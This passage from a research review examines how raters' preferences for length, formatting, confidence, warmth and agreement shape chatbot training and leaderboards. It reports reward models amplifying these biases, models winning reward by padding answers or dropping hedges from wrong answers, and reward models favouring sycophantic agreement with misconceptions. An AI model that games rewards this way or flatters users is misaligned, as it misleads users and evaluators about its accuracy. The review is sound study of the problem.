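| Summarising Reddit posts | 63% | 66% | Serving the same purpose as the post (80%) |
| Advice on a Reddit forum for academics | 58% | 58% | Answering the core question (62%) |
| Answering questions from web sources | 55% | 54% | Answering the core question (68%) |

Oh and colleagues describe the models' emphasis on length as contrary to human preferences. That is a little strong, since people chose the longer answer more often on all three tasks, though they put more weight on other things. For summaries, the number of facts predicted choices slightly better than length did, as one would expect if raters wanted information. But the two are closely related, and the method looks at one feature at a time.

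Extra length may also stop improving ratings beyond a certain point. Hu, Song and colleagues examined 5,000 comparisons from OpenAI's later work on summarising Reddit posts in *DecipherPref* (2023). They sorted the summaries into four equal groups by length and estimated a strength for each group and for features such as fluency and made-up facts. Their estimates imply that the longest group would beat the shortest about 71% of the time, but the second-longest only 51% of the time. Raters seem to have disliked summaries that were too short more than they liked very long ones.

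Raters favoured longer summaries more clearly for news articles than for Reddit posts. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the extra detail a longer summary can give about the story. A Reddit post asking for advice may have one main point, whereas a news article often has several that a reader would miss if the summary left them out.

But their method can't separate length from content, because whenever a summary wins, it counts each of the winner's features as having beaten each of the loser's. Short summaries tended to leave out much of the original, so some of the penalty for being short is probably a penalty for missing information. The two studies of summaries are not independent, because both used OpenAI's data.

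### From a slight preference to much longer answers

A preference as weak as 55% can have a large effect on a chatbot trained on the labels. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of preference labels and used each to train a language model. Human raters labelled the web question-answering dataset, WebGPT, and upvotes provided the labels for technical questions on Stack Exchange. For the third set, a dialogue dataset, a program asked a model for a good reply and a bad one and labelled them accordingly.

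Training made answers longer in all three cases. To see whether anything else had improved, the researchers grouped answers from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one), and compared rewards within each bin. If the content had improved, the new answers should have received higher rewards than old answers of the same length.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Dialogue |
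|---|---|---|---|
| How often the labels favour the longer answer | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the untrained model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| The same, after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

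For WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The gain on Stack Exchange depended less on length, perhaps because those answers were already close to the maximum length when training began.

For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. This worked about as well as normal training. The win rates come from simulated raters built on OpenAI's models, which the researchers acknowledge may themselves favour long answers.

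But the simulated raters responded to more than word count. When the researchers generated eight answers to each WebGPT question with the untrained model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of only 48%. The model trained with length as its only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Its training included a penalty for moving far from its original way of writing. The researchers suspect that this penalty ruled out repetitive filler and pushed the model to become more descriptive, in which case rewarding length also added some information.

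The WebGPT columns also show that a reward model can favor length much more strongly than human raters do. Human raters chose the longer answer 56% of the time. By the calculation in the previous section, raters with no length bias would choose it equally often if differences in quality and length correlated at only 0.18. The reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72.

Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learned. Length was a simple pattern in labels that were otherwise hard to predict. The model improved little on most comparisons. Those it predicted easily were mostly pairs in which the longer answer had won, and its confident errors usually favored the longer answer.

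They also tried discarding labels until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On Stack Exchange, its accuracy was still 62%, and a model trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens that beat the standard 257-token answers in 57% of comparisons. So the Stack Exchange labels contained something besides length that was worth learning. These results come from 2023 models with 7 billion parameters, and the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current chatbots.

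### Taking style out of a leaderboard

By 2024, users of Chatbot Arena were asking why some small, cheap models ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS, which ran the leaderboard, tried to answer this in the post *Does style matter?* (2024) by separating the effect of style from that of content.

Style control adds four terms to the leaderboard's usual Bradley–Terry formula, in which s_A and s_B are the two chatbots' scores:

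P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

Each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature: length, number of headings, number of lists, or amount of bold type. Each g is the weight voters appear to give that feature, and is the same for every chatbot. The regression estimates the scores and weights together, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the scores.

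The differences are relative. For length, the researchers calculate z as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B) and then rescale it. Before rescaling, a 20-token gap gives a difference of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Because each chatbot has its own score, the weights depend on whether a chatbot does better than usual against a given rival when its answer is relatively long, not simply on better chatbots writing more. The estimated weight was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If LMSYS rescaled the features in the usual way, by their standard deviations, one standard deviation of extra length raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%. That equals about 43 points on the leaderboard's scale, slightly more than the 39 points between first and 22nd place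 in November 2026. One standard deviation more lists raises the chance only to 51%.

Formatting looked more important when LMSYS left length out of the regression. The weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. Movva and colleagues found that formatting had a much bigger effect on Arena votes, 19 percentage points with length held fixed. But they treated headings, lists and bold type as one feature, and did not adjust for which chatbot wrote the answer. Chatbots that used a lot of formatting may also have been better in other ways.

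Controlling for style rearranged much of the ranking:

| Chatbot | Original rank | Length controlled | Layout controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After the rankings were adjusted for style, three chatbots that had shared sixth place moved to fourth, eleventh and eighteenth. The two that fell were both small models. On a subset of harder requests, GPT-4o mini dropped from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first. The top model on the main list kept its place, so votes didn't depend on style alone.

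LMSYS cautions that the adjusted ranking may not be the true one, because the analysis is observational and something else could make an answer both longer and better. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps adds words and may also help the chatbot reach the right answer. The regression would attribute some of that improvement to length. LMSYS also concedes that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". A visitor who wanted a full explanation may have had good reason to vote for the longer answer, but style control removes the advantage an answer gains from such votes along with the advantage it gains from padding.

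### How the leaderboard treats style now

Arena has kept style control and extended it. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the emotional tone of an answer to the list of features, after noticing that newer chatbots seemed more expressive. The same problem applies, since cheerful answers might also be better. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, the weights on style had stayed fairly stable, so voters had apparently not learned to ignore it.

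The weights vary with the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says the operators noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects on answers from chatbots that search the web. They switched the search leaderboard's default to the ordinary ranking while they studied this, which implies that style control was the default on at least some other boards.

For text, Arena still lists style control in its FAQ as a use of its rating model, and a style-controlled text table was still available in 2026. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti, a user of the data-sharing site Hugging Face, complained that the table lacked a Gemini model that had reached the top ten on Arena's website. Someone from Arena then updated the table by hand.

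In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases, adding a term for each to the regression. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and found that voters in these favoured the answer on the left. Chatbots also did better when the earlier part of the conversation came from a model made by the same company. Correcting for position is much easier to defend than correcting for length, because nobody thinks an answer is better for being on the left.

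Arena has also started to rely less on votes. Its ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses what people did with the results, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again. A user may be impressed by a long report and still not download it.

### Citations as a visible sign of effort

In the 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers that Hou and colleagues analysed in August 2026, more citations slightly hurt an answer, while a wider spread of sources slightly helped. Citations are a newer marker of quality, and a long list suggests a lot of reading, but these results suggest that raters don't take that at face value.

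The same pattern appeared in a second dataset, ResearchQA, which has 169 comparisons by raters who had PhDs or were studying for them. An answer's win rate was 11.7 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in the spread of its sources, but 6.5 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the number of citations. It was 10.1 points lower for each standard deviation increase in mismatches between the citations in the text and the list at the end. These raters could open the cited sources, and at least some of them seem to have considered more than the number of citations. However, these are correlations, and this dataset is small.

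Hou and colleagues also tested four language models as judges by editing only the references in an answer. The judges, which could not open the sources, chose the edited answer 6 to 20 percentage points less often when the publication years were wrong or the words in the titles were shuffled. The drop was only 2 to 4 points when the links were attached to the wrong titles, although a reader trying to check a claim might find that fault the most annoying. All four judges penalised a wrong past year more than a future one, even though a source cannot have been published in the future.

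We can't infer much about human raters from these results, because people might spot a paper from the future at once or never look at the dates. Researchers could run the same test on people.

### Are longer answers simply better?

One defence of raters is that they prefer longer answers because these contain more of what people need. If so, length should not affect ratings among answers with the same amount of useful information. Independent checks should also find the longer answers more accurate or complete.

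The larger of Hou and colleagues' datasets supports the defence. Their regression adjusted for which chatbots wrote the answers and for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. Unique content raised the win rate by 4.2 points for each standard deviation. Extra length lowered it by 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Hu and colleagues' results point the same way. Raters of Reddit summaries strongly disliked facts that strayed from the main point, so padding a summary with such facts would make it longer and less popular.

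In ResearchQA, however, length raised the win rate by 21.4 points with unique content held fixed, and unique content had no clear effect. That figure may overstate how strongly raters preferred length, because every comparison was between the same two chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, and the regression had no term for which of them wrote an answer. If one usually wrote more and was also better for some other reason, the regression would attribute that advantage to length. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in the raters and in how the data were collected may also explain the contrast.

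Studies that plant a known flaw avoid some of this uncertainty. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that the raters were too lenient towards factual errors. A rater who overlooks a planted error can't justify it by saying that the answer was more complete. The finding doesn't show that length distracted the raters, but it weakens the assumption that they would have noticed if a longer answer was less accurate.

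The defence is most convincing for answers that would otherwise be too short. It is weaker once an answer covers what the user asked, and the Reddit summaries suggest that raters see little benefit in adding more.

Clear cases of people preferring the shorter answer are harder to find in these datasets. The closest is the larger citation dataset, where longer answers did slightly worse, though the effect is uncertain. The 148-token answers to technical questions also beat longer ones, but the judges were simulated. It would make sense for people to prefer shorter answers when a question has a definite answer, since someone who wants a line of code to fix an error has little use for background on the programming language.

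Averages may also hide raters who want opposite things. WebGPT's raters chose the shorter answer in 44% of comparisons. That could mean that every rater slightly preferred longer answers, or that a little over half liked thorough answers and the rest liked brief ones. Zhang and colleagues found that length contributed to about 40% of the disputes they examined, which makes the second explanation at least plausible. If it is right, a developer who corrects the "length bias" by penalising long answers will please the raters who like brief answers at the expense of those who like thorough ones.

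## Fluency, confidence and politeness

Fluency is how smoothly a text reads, confidence is how sure it sounds, and politeness is how considerate it is towards the reader. Suppose a chatbot tells a user who missed a flight, "The fare rules entitle you to a refund." This is fluent and confident, but neither polite nor rude. "I think the fare rules may entitle you to a refund" is just as fluent but less confident. Adding "I'm sorry you missed your flight" makes either version more polite but no more confident.

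### Why smooth text seems true

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "processing fluency", and have found that it makes statements seem truer. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people claims such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read claims true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones. Repeating a claim has a similar effect. A common explanation is that familiar things are easier to take in, so ease of reading feels like familiarity, and familiar claims are more often true. Ease of reading would then be a sensible cue to truth that sometimes misleads, as when it comes from the colour of the text.

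These experiments used single sentences on subjects people knew little about. Raters reading a whole answer have more information to judge it by, and clear prose may be part of what makes the answer good. A well-written answer may plausibly seem more accurate than it is, but the experiments don't show how much this changes ratings of AI outputs.

Asking for separate scores doesn't fully solve the problem. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), which draws lessons for language model developers from older machine translation research, notes that people's scores for fluency and adequacy (whether a text gets the content right) tend to be correlated. It takes this as a sign that people struggle to separate the two, though the scores may also be correlated because better systems improve at both.

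By 2021, good grammar was already a poor way to tell a machine's writing from a person's. For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) had 780 crowd workers read five texts each and say whether a person or a machine had written them. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from OpenAI's GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when they came from the larger GPT-3.

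The workers had to decide whether a human or a machine had written each text, not rate its quality. The question had a right answer, but they had no instructions on what to look for. In a sample of 150 explanations from the GPT-3 groups, 47% of the points they made were about form, such as grammar, spelling and style, and only 25% were about meaning. Some workers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer, while others took them as a sign of a machine.

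Clark and colleagues tried three kinds of brief training on new groups of workers, and none helped much. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 55% after three practice texts with explained answers, and 53% after practice with pairs of texts. Only the three practice texts made a statistically significant difference, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. After the practice, half of the points people wrote were now about meaning, so they had apparently learned to consider more sensible features.

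Nearly all outputs from current models are fluent, so fluency does little to distinguish one answer from another. The instructions in *Beyond Surface Alignment* nonetheless give it the most weight, ahead of relevance and substance.

Fluency may still matter in a way that comparisons don't reveal. Clumsy writing used to be a useful sign that an answer might be wrong. Now that wrong answers read as well as right ones, raters have to check the content, which takes longer.

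### An undefined score and ten named errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared ratings on an undefined goal with ratings on defined ones. Crowd workers judged 900 texts, which were summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest.

One group gave each text a score from 1 to 5 by "whatever criteria you think are important", imagining how happy they would be with it as users. A separate group answered yes or no to whether each text contained any of ten errors:

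- harmful or offensive content
- mistakes in grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do something a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes a figure in the article
- self-contradiction

The researchers then used regression to predict the first group's scores from the second group's errors:

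predicted score = baseline − (w₁ × refusal) − (w₂ × factual error) − …

Each error counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not, and each w is the number of points that error takes off the score. Lasso, the fitting method, adds a small penalty for every unit of weight, so an error type gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty.

Six of the ten types received a weight. Refusals lowered the score most, far more than factual errors or inconsistency with the request did. For example, the error group found factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written texts, more than in any model's outputs, but the other group still ranked those texts third out of five for overall quality.

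The zero weights are weak evidence that people ignored those errors, because the errors were rare. In the standard version of Lasso, with the penalty the researchers chose, an error found in 1% of texts gets no weight unless it lowers the score by about a full point. Fluency mistakes appeared in about 1% of these texts, so people may have disliked bad grammar even though the regression gave it no weight. Refusals were nearly as rare, at about 2%, but still received a large weight.

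The reason factual errors had so little effect on overall scores is less clear. The people giving those scores may not have noticed the errors. The error group had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and received 60p for each pair of texts, while the scoring group had no such instructions and received 30p. The error group's marks were also less reliable for facts than for refusals, with agreement of 0.64 compared with 0.94 (1 would be perfect), and random mistakes in those marks would make factual errors seem to matter less. Or the scorers may have noticed the errors but reasonably judged refusals to be worse, because a refusal gives the user nothing, while a guide with one wrong detail may still be useful. Whichever explanation is right, developers can't rely on a single overall score to detect poor accuracy.

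The error group also gave overall scores after checking for errors. For almost every error type, these scores followed the errors more closely than the first group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for particular errors influenced what people then counted as good. That is likely, but even without such an influence, two judgements by the same person would tend to match more closely than judgements by different people.

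### A true answer to the wrong question

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response that the same model had written to a different request. For example, correct instructions for making sloe gin might appear under a request to summarise a news article. Annotators scored the mismatched response lower than the other response in over 97% of cases.

Moving a response to another request also tests for a halo effect, because it makes the response irrelevant but not more repetitive or less true. People rightly rated the mismatched responses as less relevant and less consistent with the request, and did not rate them as more repetitive. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, though neither depends on the request.

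Some annotators may have meant that the gin recipe was the wrong answer to the question, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. That doesn't explain why annotators saw self-contradictions, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the question. More likely, they decided early that the response was bad and then saw more faults in it.

### Confident mistakes

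Hosking and colleagues next varied how assertive and how complex the responses were. They gave the models hidden instructions, such as to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Other instructions asked for simple words or technical language. This produced 1,500 new responses. Crowd workers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked about 300 of the responses themselves. These are the shares in which each found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

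| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers missed errors in every group, and missed the most in the assertive responses. They found the most factual errors in the cautious responses and the fewest in the assertive ones, although the researchers found more in the assertive responses than in the cautious ones. Complexity made little difference to how many errors the workers reported.

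The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 responses for each instruction, so the difference between their 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger number of missed errors in assertive responses. The researchers also designed the experiment and could presumably recognise an assertive response, and they acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

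The instructions changed the content of the responses as well as their tone. Under the cautious instruction, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead, which is a worse answer in any tone. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. Workers have more to check in a longer response for the same pay, so length may explain why they missed some of the errors in assertive responses. To isolate the effect of confidence, researchers would have to keep every claim the same and change only phrases such as "certainly" and "I think".

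Another group of workers rated how assertive each response was, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the overall quality scores. The correlation for complexity was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people gave responses higher scores for sounding sure, or whether good responses sounded surer because they had more substance.

Two further reasons count against reading the 0.68 correlation as the strength of a bias. The form asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and people are likely to think a response that persuades them is good. The hidden instructions also produced unusually timid and unusually bold responses, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation. Ordinary answers from one chatbot would probably vary less and show a weaker correlation.

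Hosking and colleagues also compared models. At the same level of quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with a reward model, sounded more assertive than the others, and the larger of two Cohere models sounded less assertive. So models can differ in assertiveness without differing in quality, and training on preferences may increase assertiveness more than quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary. No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the experiment with current models.

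### The penalty for hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tried to determine whether raters reward certainty or only punish doubt. It counted expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and hedges, such as "I think" or "perhaps", in four preference datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so about 47% of the hedged texts were chosen. Expressions of certainty also did slightly worse than average, appearing in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. Plain statements did better than either. These raters seem to have disliked hedging without particularly liking phrases such as "I'm sure". The differences are small, and hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

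An openly available reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings such as "The answer is", 0.82 for expressions of certainty, and −1.86 for hedges. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain opening would beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time. Reward models exaggerated a slight human preference for length in a similar way. However, the gap is probably smaller for real answers, because the researchers scored openings alone and the model had learned from full texts.

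In an experiment for the same paper, 25 people saw hard questions about capital cities, each with only the beginning of a chatbot's answer. They chose to rely on the chatbot nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and about as often when it made a plain statement. When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A chatbot can therefore sound certain just by leaving out hedges such as "I think".

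Arena votes show a similar pattern. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare the answers in 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024 on a list of traits. The more confident answer won more often than it lost, by 10 percentage points. The answer that admitted more uncertainty or limitations lost more often than it won, by 5 points. This method counts a plain statement as more confident than a hedged one, so the result doesn't show that Arena's voters liked emphatic certainty.

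The more factually correct answer was ahead by 11 points, only slightly more than the more confident answer. This does not establish that voters valued confidence almost as much as truth, because the language model judged which answer was more correct, confident answers may often be correct, and the analysis covers one trait at a time.

Raters can have good reason to mark down hedged answers. In tests of nine models, *Relying on the Unreliable* found that answers containing a hedge were right 32% of the time and answers expressing certainty 53% of the time, when guessing would have scored 25%. A rater who couldn't check the facts would have been right more often by picking the confident answer. But if developers train a chatbot on those picks, it can earn a higher reward by dropping "I think" from its wrong answers, which is much easier than correcting them. Confidence would then stop being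 a useful sign of accuracy. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

A hedge also gives the user information. If the chatbot isn't sure about the fare rules and says "I think", the user knows to check them before writing to the airline. A wrong answer with that warning is less harmful than the same answer without it, but a rater who cares only about whether an answer is right has no reason to give credit for the hedge.

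People can ignore hedges when they know the right answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people judged answers to factual questions against a reference answer, and neither hedges nor expressions of certainty noticeably affected their judgments. Language models doing similar work did show a bias. The human sample is small, but it makes sense that people rely less on tone when they can check the answer.

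A model's confidence also affects how sure people are of their own answers. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,364 participants answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer. Their average confidence rose from 67% to 78% when they saw only the answer, and from 69% to 85% when they also saw how confident the model was. Their final accuracy was about 70% in both cases. Seeing a model's confidence might likewise make raters more certain of their judgments without making them more accurate.

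### Politeness and warmth

The evidence on politeness is thinner. The ideal study would vary only the politeness of a set of answers and ask people to rate the quality of each version. The closest studies either measured something other than quality or changed more than the tone.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) came closest to changing only the tone. The researchers had 199 people answer six difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. Half the people used a neutral chatbot. The other half got the same answers rewritten in a friendly style with emojis, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further. People rated the friendly version 5.7 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.8.

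When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would give the same answer it did. Someone with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral version would agree with the warm one about 67% of the time. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because it was statistically significant (p = 0.030). But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right (p = 0.057), so warmth may simply make people a little more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether or not it is right. Across all the questions, the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Agreement also differs from a quality rating, since someone can accept an answer while finding its tone irritating.

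Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, did collect ratings. They instructed a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, separately, the same three levels of competence. Fifty-eight people, most of them young, talked to every combination and rated it on seven-point scales. These are the average gains over the minimal level:

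| | Usefulness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Medium warmth | +0.67 | +0.54 |
| Maximal warmth | +0.53 | +0.60 |
| Medium competence | +2.56 | +1.97 |
| Maximal competence | +3.02 | +2.31 |

Warmth raised ratings, but much less than competence did, and going from medium to maximal warmth had no measurable effect. People may have penalized a cold chatbot more than they rewarded a warm one. The instructions covered both what the chatbot said and how it said it, so warmer replies may also have included more useful advice.

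*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025), however, found that the chosen answers in five preference datasets sounded less human on average than the rejected ones. It measured how human a text sounds by using an older language model to estimate how likely the text was to follow "he said" or "she said" rather than "it said". The chosen answers also scored lower on a similar measure of warmth.

The friendlier replies often came from weaker models, and the examples suggest that raters may have rejected them for being unhelpful or false rather than for being warm. In one pair, a user asked how to make some code run asynchronously. The losing reply began, "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the winner began to explain how. In another, a chatbot lost after claiming to be 30 years old.

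Cheng and colleagues then trained a model to sound less human and had people compare it with the original on 500 requests. The new model won 40% of the comparisons and the original won 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some raters liked the original for being "friendly" and "engaging", while others found it "too friendly". One objected to an AI implying that it was sorry when it has no feelings. Raters could therefore have strong and opposite tastes even when the average preference is near zero, as can also happen with length.

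People may also mind rudeness more than they value courtesy. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of chatbots that give feedback, participants described a blunt chatbot as bossy and condescending. Their comments on the polite one were mostly positive or neutral, but rarely enthusiastic.

If politeness is part of the goal, as it was in Anthropic's 2022 instructions, raters are right to reward it, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models for warmth made them less accurate. Warmth can also turn into flattery, which affects raters differently.

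### Why no tone wins everywhere

Preferences on tone varied more across datasets than preferences on length. Movva and colleagues found that a formal tone helped in PRISM, while slang and jokes helped on Reddit. Findeis and colleagues, using a different method, also found that PRISM's participants preferred politer and less casual language. In MultiPref, both expert and non-expert raters favoured more formal answers.

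Part of the reason may be the topic. PRISM focuses on controversial subjects, where a joke or a chatty opinion can seem out of place. Cheng and colleagues found that PRISM participants preferred less human-sounding answers overall, but not in reply to greetings, where a response like "State your query" would sound strange. This preference did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with chatbots, so within PRISM the topic seems to matter more than these traits of the rater. Reddit differs from PRISM in both topics and users, so we can't tell which accounts for the contrast between them.

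Tone is riskier to learn from preference labels than its small average effects suggest, because the tone raters prefer depends on the context. Raters who like a joke in a poem about a goldfish may dislike one in a reply about a missed flight, and both reactions are sensible. Training a chatbot with a reward model based mostly on ratings of poems could lead it to joke with people who have missed a flight.

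## Agreement with the rater's own views

Raters may also like a reply because of the side it takes. Suppose a user who missed a flight writes, "I think the airline cheated me", and asks a chatbot for help with a complaint. A reply that says the airline did cheat agrees with an opinion stated in the prompt. A reply that adds that airlines make too much money from missed flights may match a view the rater holds but nobody has mentioned. A reply that says the user has handled a stressful day brilliantly praises the user without taking a position on the airline.

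Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Agreeing with the user isn't sycophantic in itself, since the airline may really have cheated.

### When the rater is also the user

In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in PRISM and on Arena, the person who rates a reply also wrote the prompt. In other projects, the rater reads someone else's prompt.

When the rater is the user, the opinion in the prompt is usually the rater's own, so a preference for replies that agree with the prompt looks the same as a preference for replies that agree with the rater. Paid raters complicate this because they may type opinions they don't hold just to start a conversation. A third-party rater can disagree with the user. For example, a rater who thinks late passengers have only themselves to blame may mark down a reply that sides with a user who arrived late. Third parties may also find praise for the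 user grovelling because it isn't meant for them.

Researchers could separate these effects by showing the same replies to third parties on both sides of an issue. If both groups favoured replies that agreed with the user, they would be rewarding deference to users, whereas if each group favoured replies that matched its own opinion, they would be rewarding agreement with themselves. None of the studies below does quite this.

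### What Anthropic's labels rewarded

The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 random pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness, and agreement with the user's stated preferences, biases and beliefs. A feature scored +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if response B did, and 0 if they were about equal. A regression then predicted the raters' choices by giving each feature a weight, much as Arena's style control does, but without a score for each chatbot.

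The regression was Bayesian, so the researchers began with an assumption about the weights and used the labels to update it. They assumed that each weight was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive.

Matching the user's beliefs was one of the features that most increased a response's chance of being chosen. With everything else equal, no feature raised that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. More truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. When the researchers left out part of the data or dropped a feature, matching the user's beliefs stayed among the strongest features, though sounding authoritative sometimes ranked higher.

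The result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it sounds. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 judge agreement with the user's explicit and implied views separately, but their regression could not reliably tell the two apart, so they reported the combined effect. This probably gave belief-matching an advantage in the ranking, because the other features each had only one weight. The feature also covered preferences. If a user says they are vegetarian and asks for a recipe, a response without meat agrees better with their stated preference, but it isn't sycophantic.

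### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

To test false beliefs directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as "climate change is a hoax" and the belief that the sun is yellow when seen from space. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, assigned to each being true. An imaginary user stated a misconception and asked for a comment, and received one reply that explained the error and another that agreed. To make the agreeing reply as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair of replies.

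The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They were third parties, so the result doesn't show that people reward agreement with opinions they have stated. Some may have found the false reply more persuasive, and others may have already believed the misconception. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to know what each worker believed beforehand. They warn that some of the statements they used as misconceptions may be true.

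The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than a correction with no explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. The correction may have scored lower because it lacked detail. When it included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, though the agreeing reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

Training on such a reward model had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased during this stage of Claude 2's training, but the model was already sycophantic before the stage began, so preference labels can't have been the only cause.

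### Opinions on Arena

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used a similar regression on 5,240 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users do the voting. GPT-4-Turbo assessed the answers on 29 properties, and the regression had separate weights for different types of request.

The user had expressed a subjective opinion in 388 of the comparisons. In these, supporting that opinion raised an answer's chance of winning more than any other property, including rich information and good formatting. Admitting limits ranked last. In casual conversation, correcting the user's mistakes was also among the three least popular properties. These rankings are uncertain because 388 comparisons are few for estimating the weights of so many properties.

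Voters may have disliked admitted limits because they reward confidence, or because they objected to getting no answer. A chatbot that says it can't do something usually doesn't do it, and the 29 properties did not include whether an answer was a refusal. Voters particularly disliked admitted limits in casual conversation and in response to unsafe requests, which fits the second explanation.

Li and colleagues also conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo. When two answers were otherwise equal, the one with fewer severe errors had a 63% chance of winning with human voters and a 76% chance with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4-Turbo, since its own judgments also determined what counted as an error.

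### When the user is right

Neither study separated deserved from undeserved agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for three datasets. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claims were valid and to place each response on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly agreeing.

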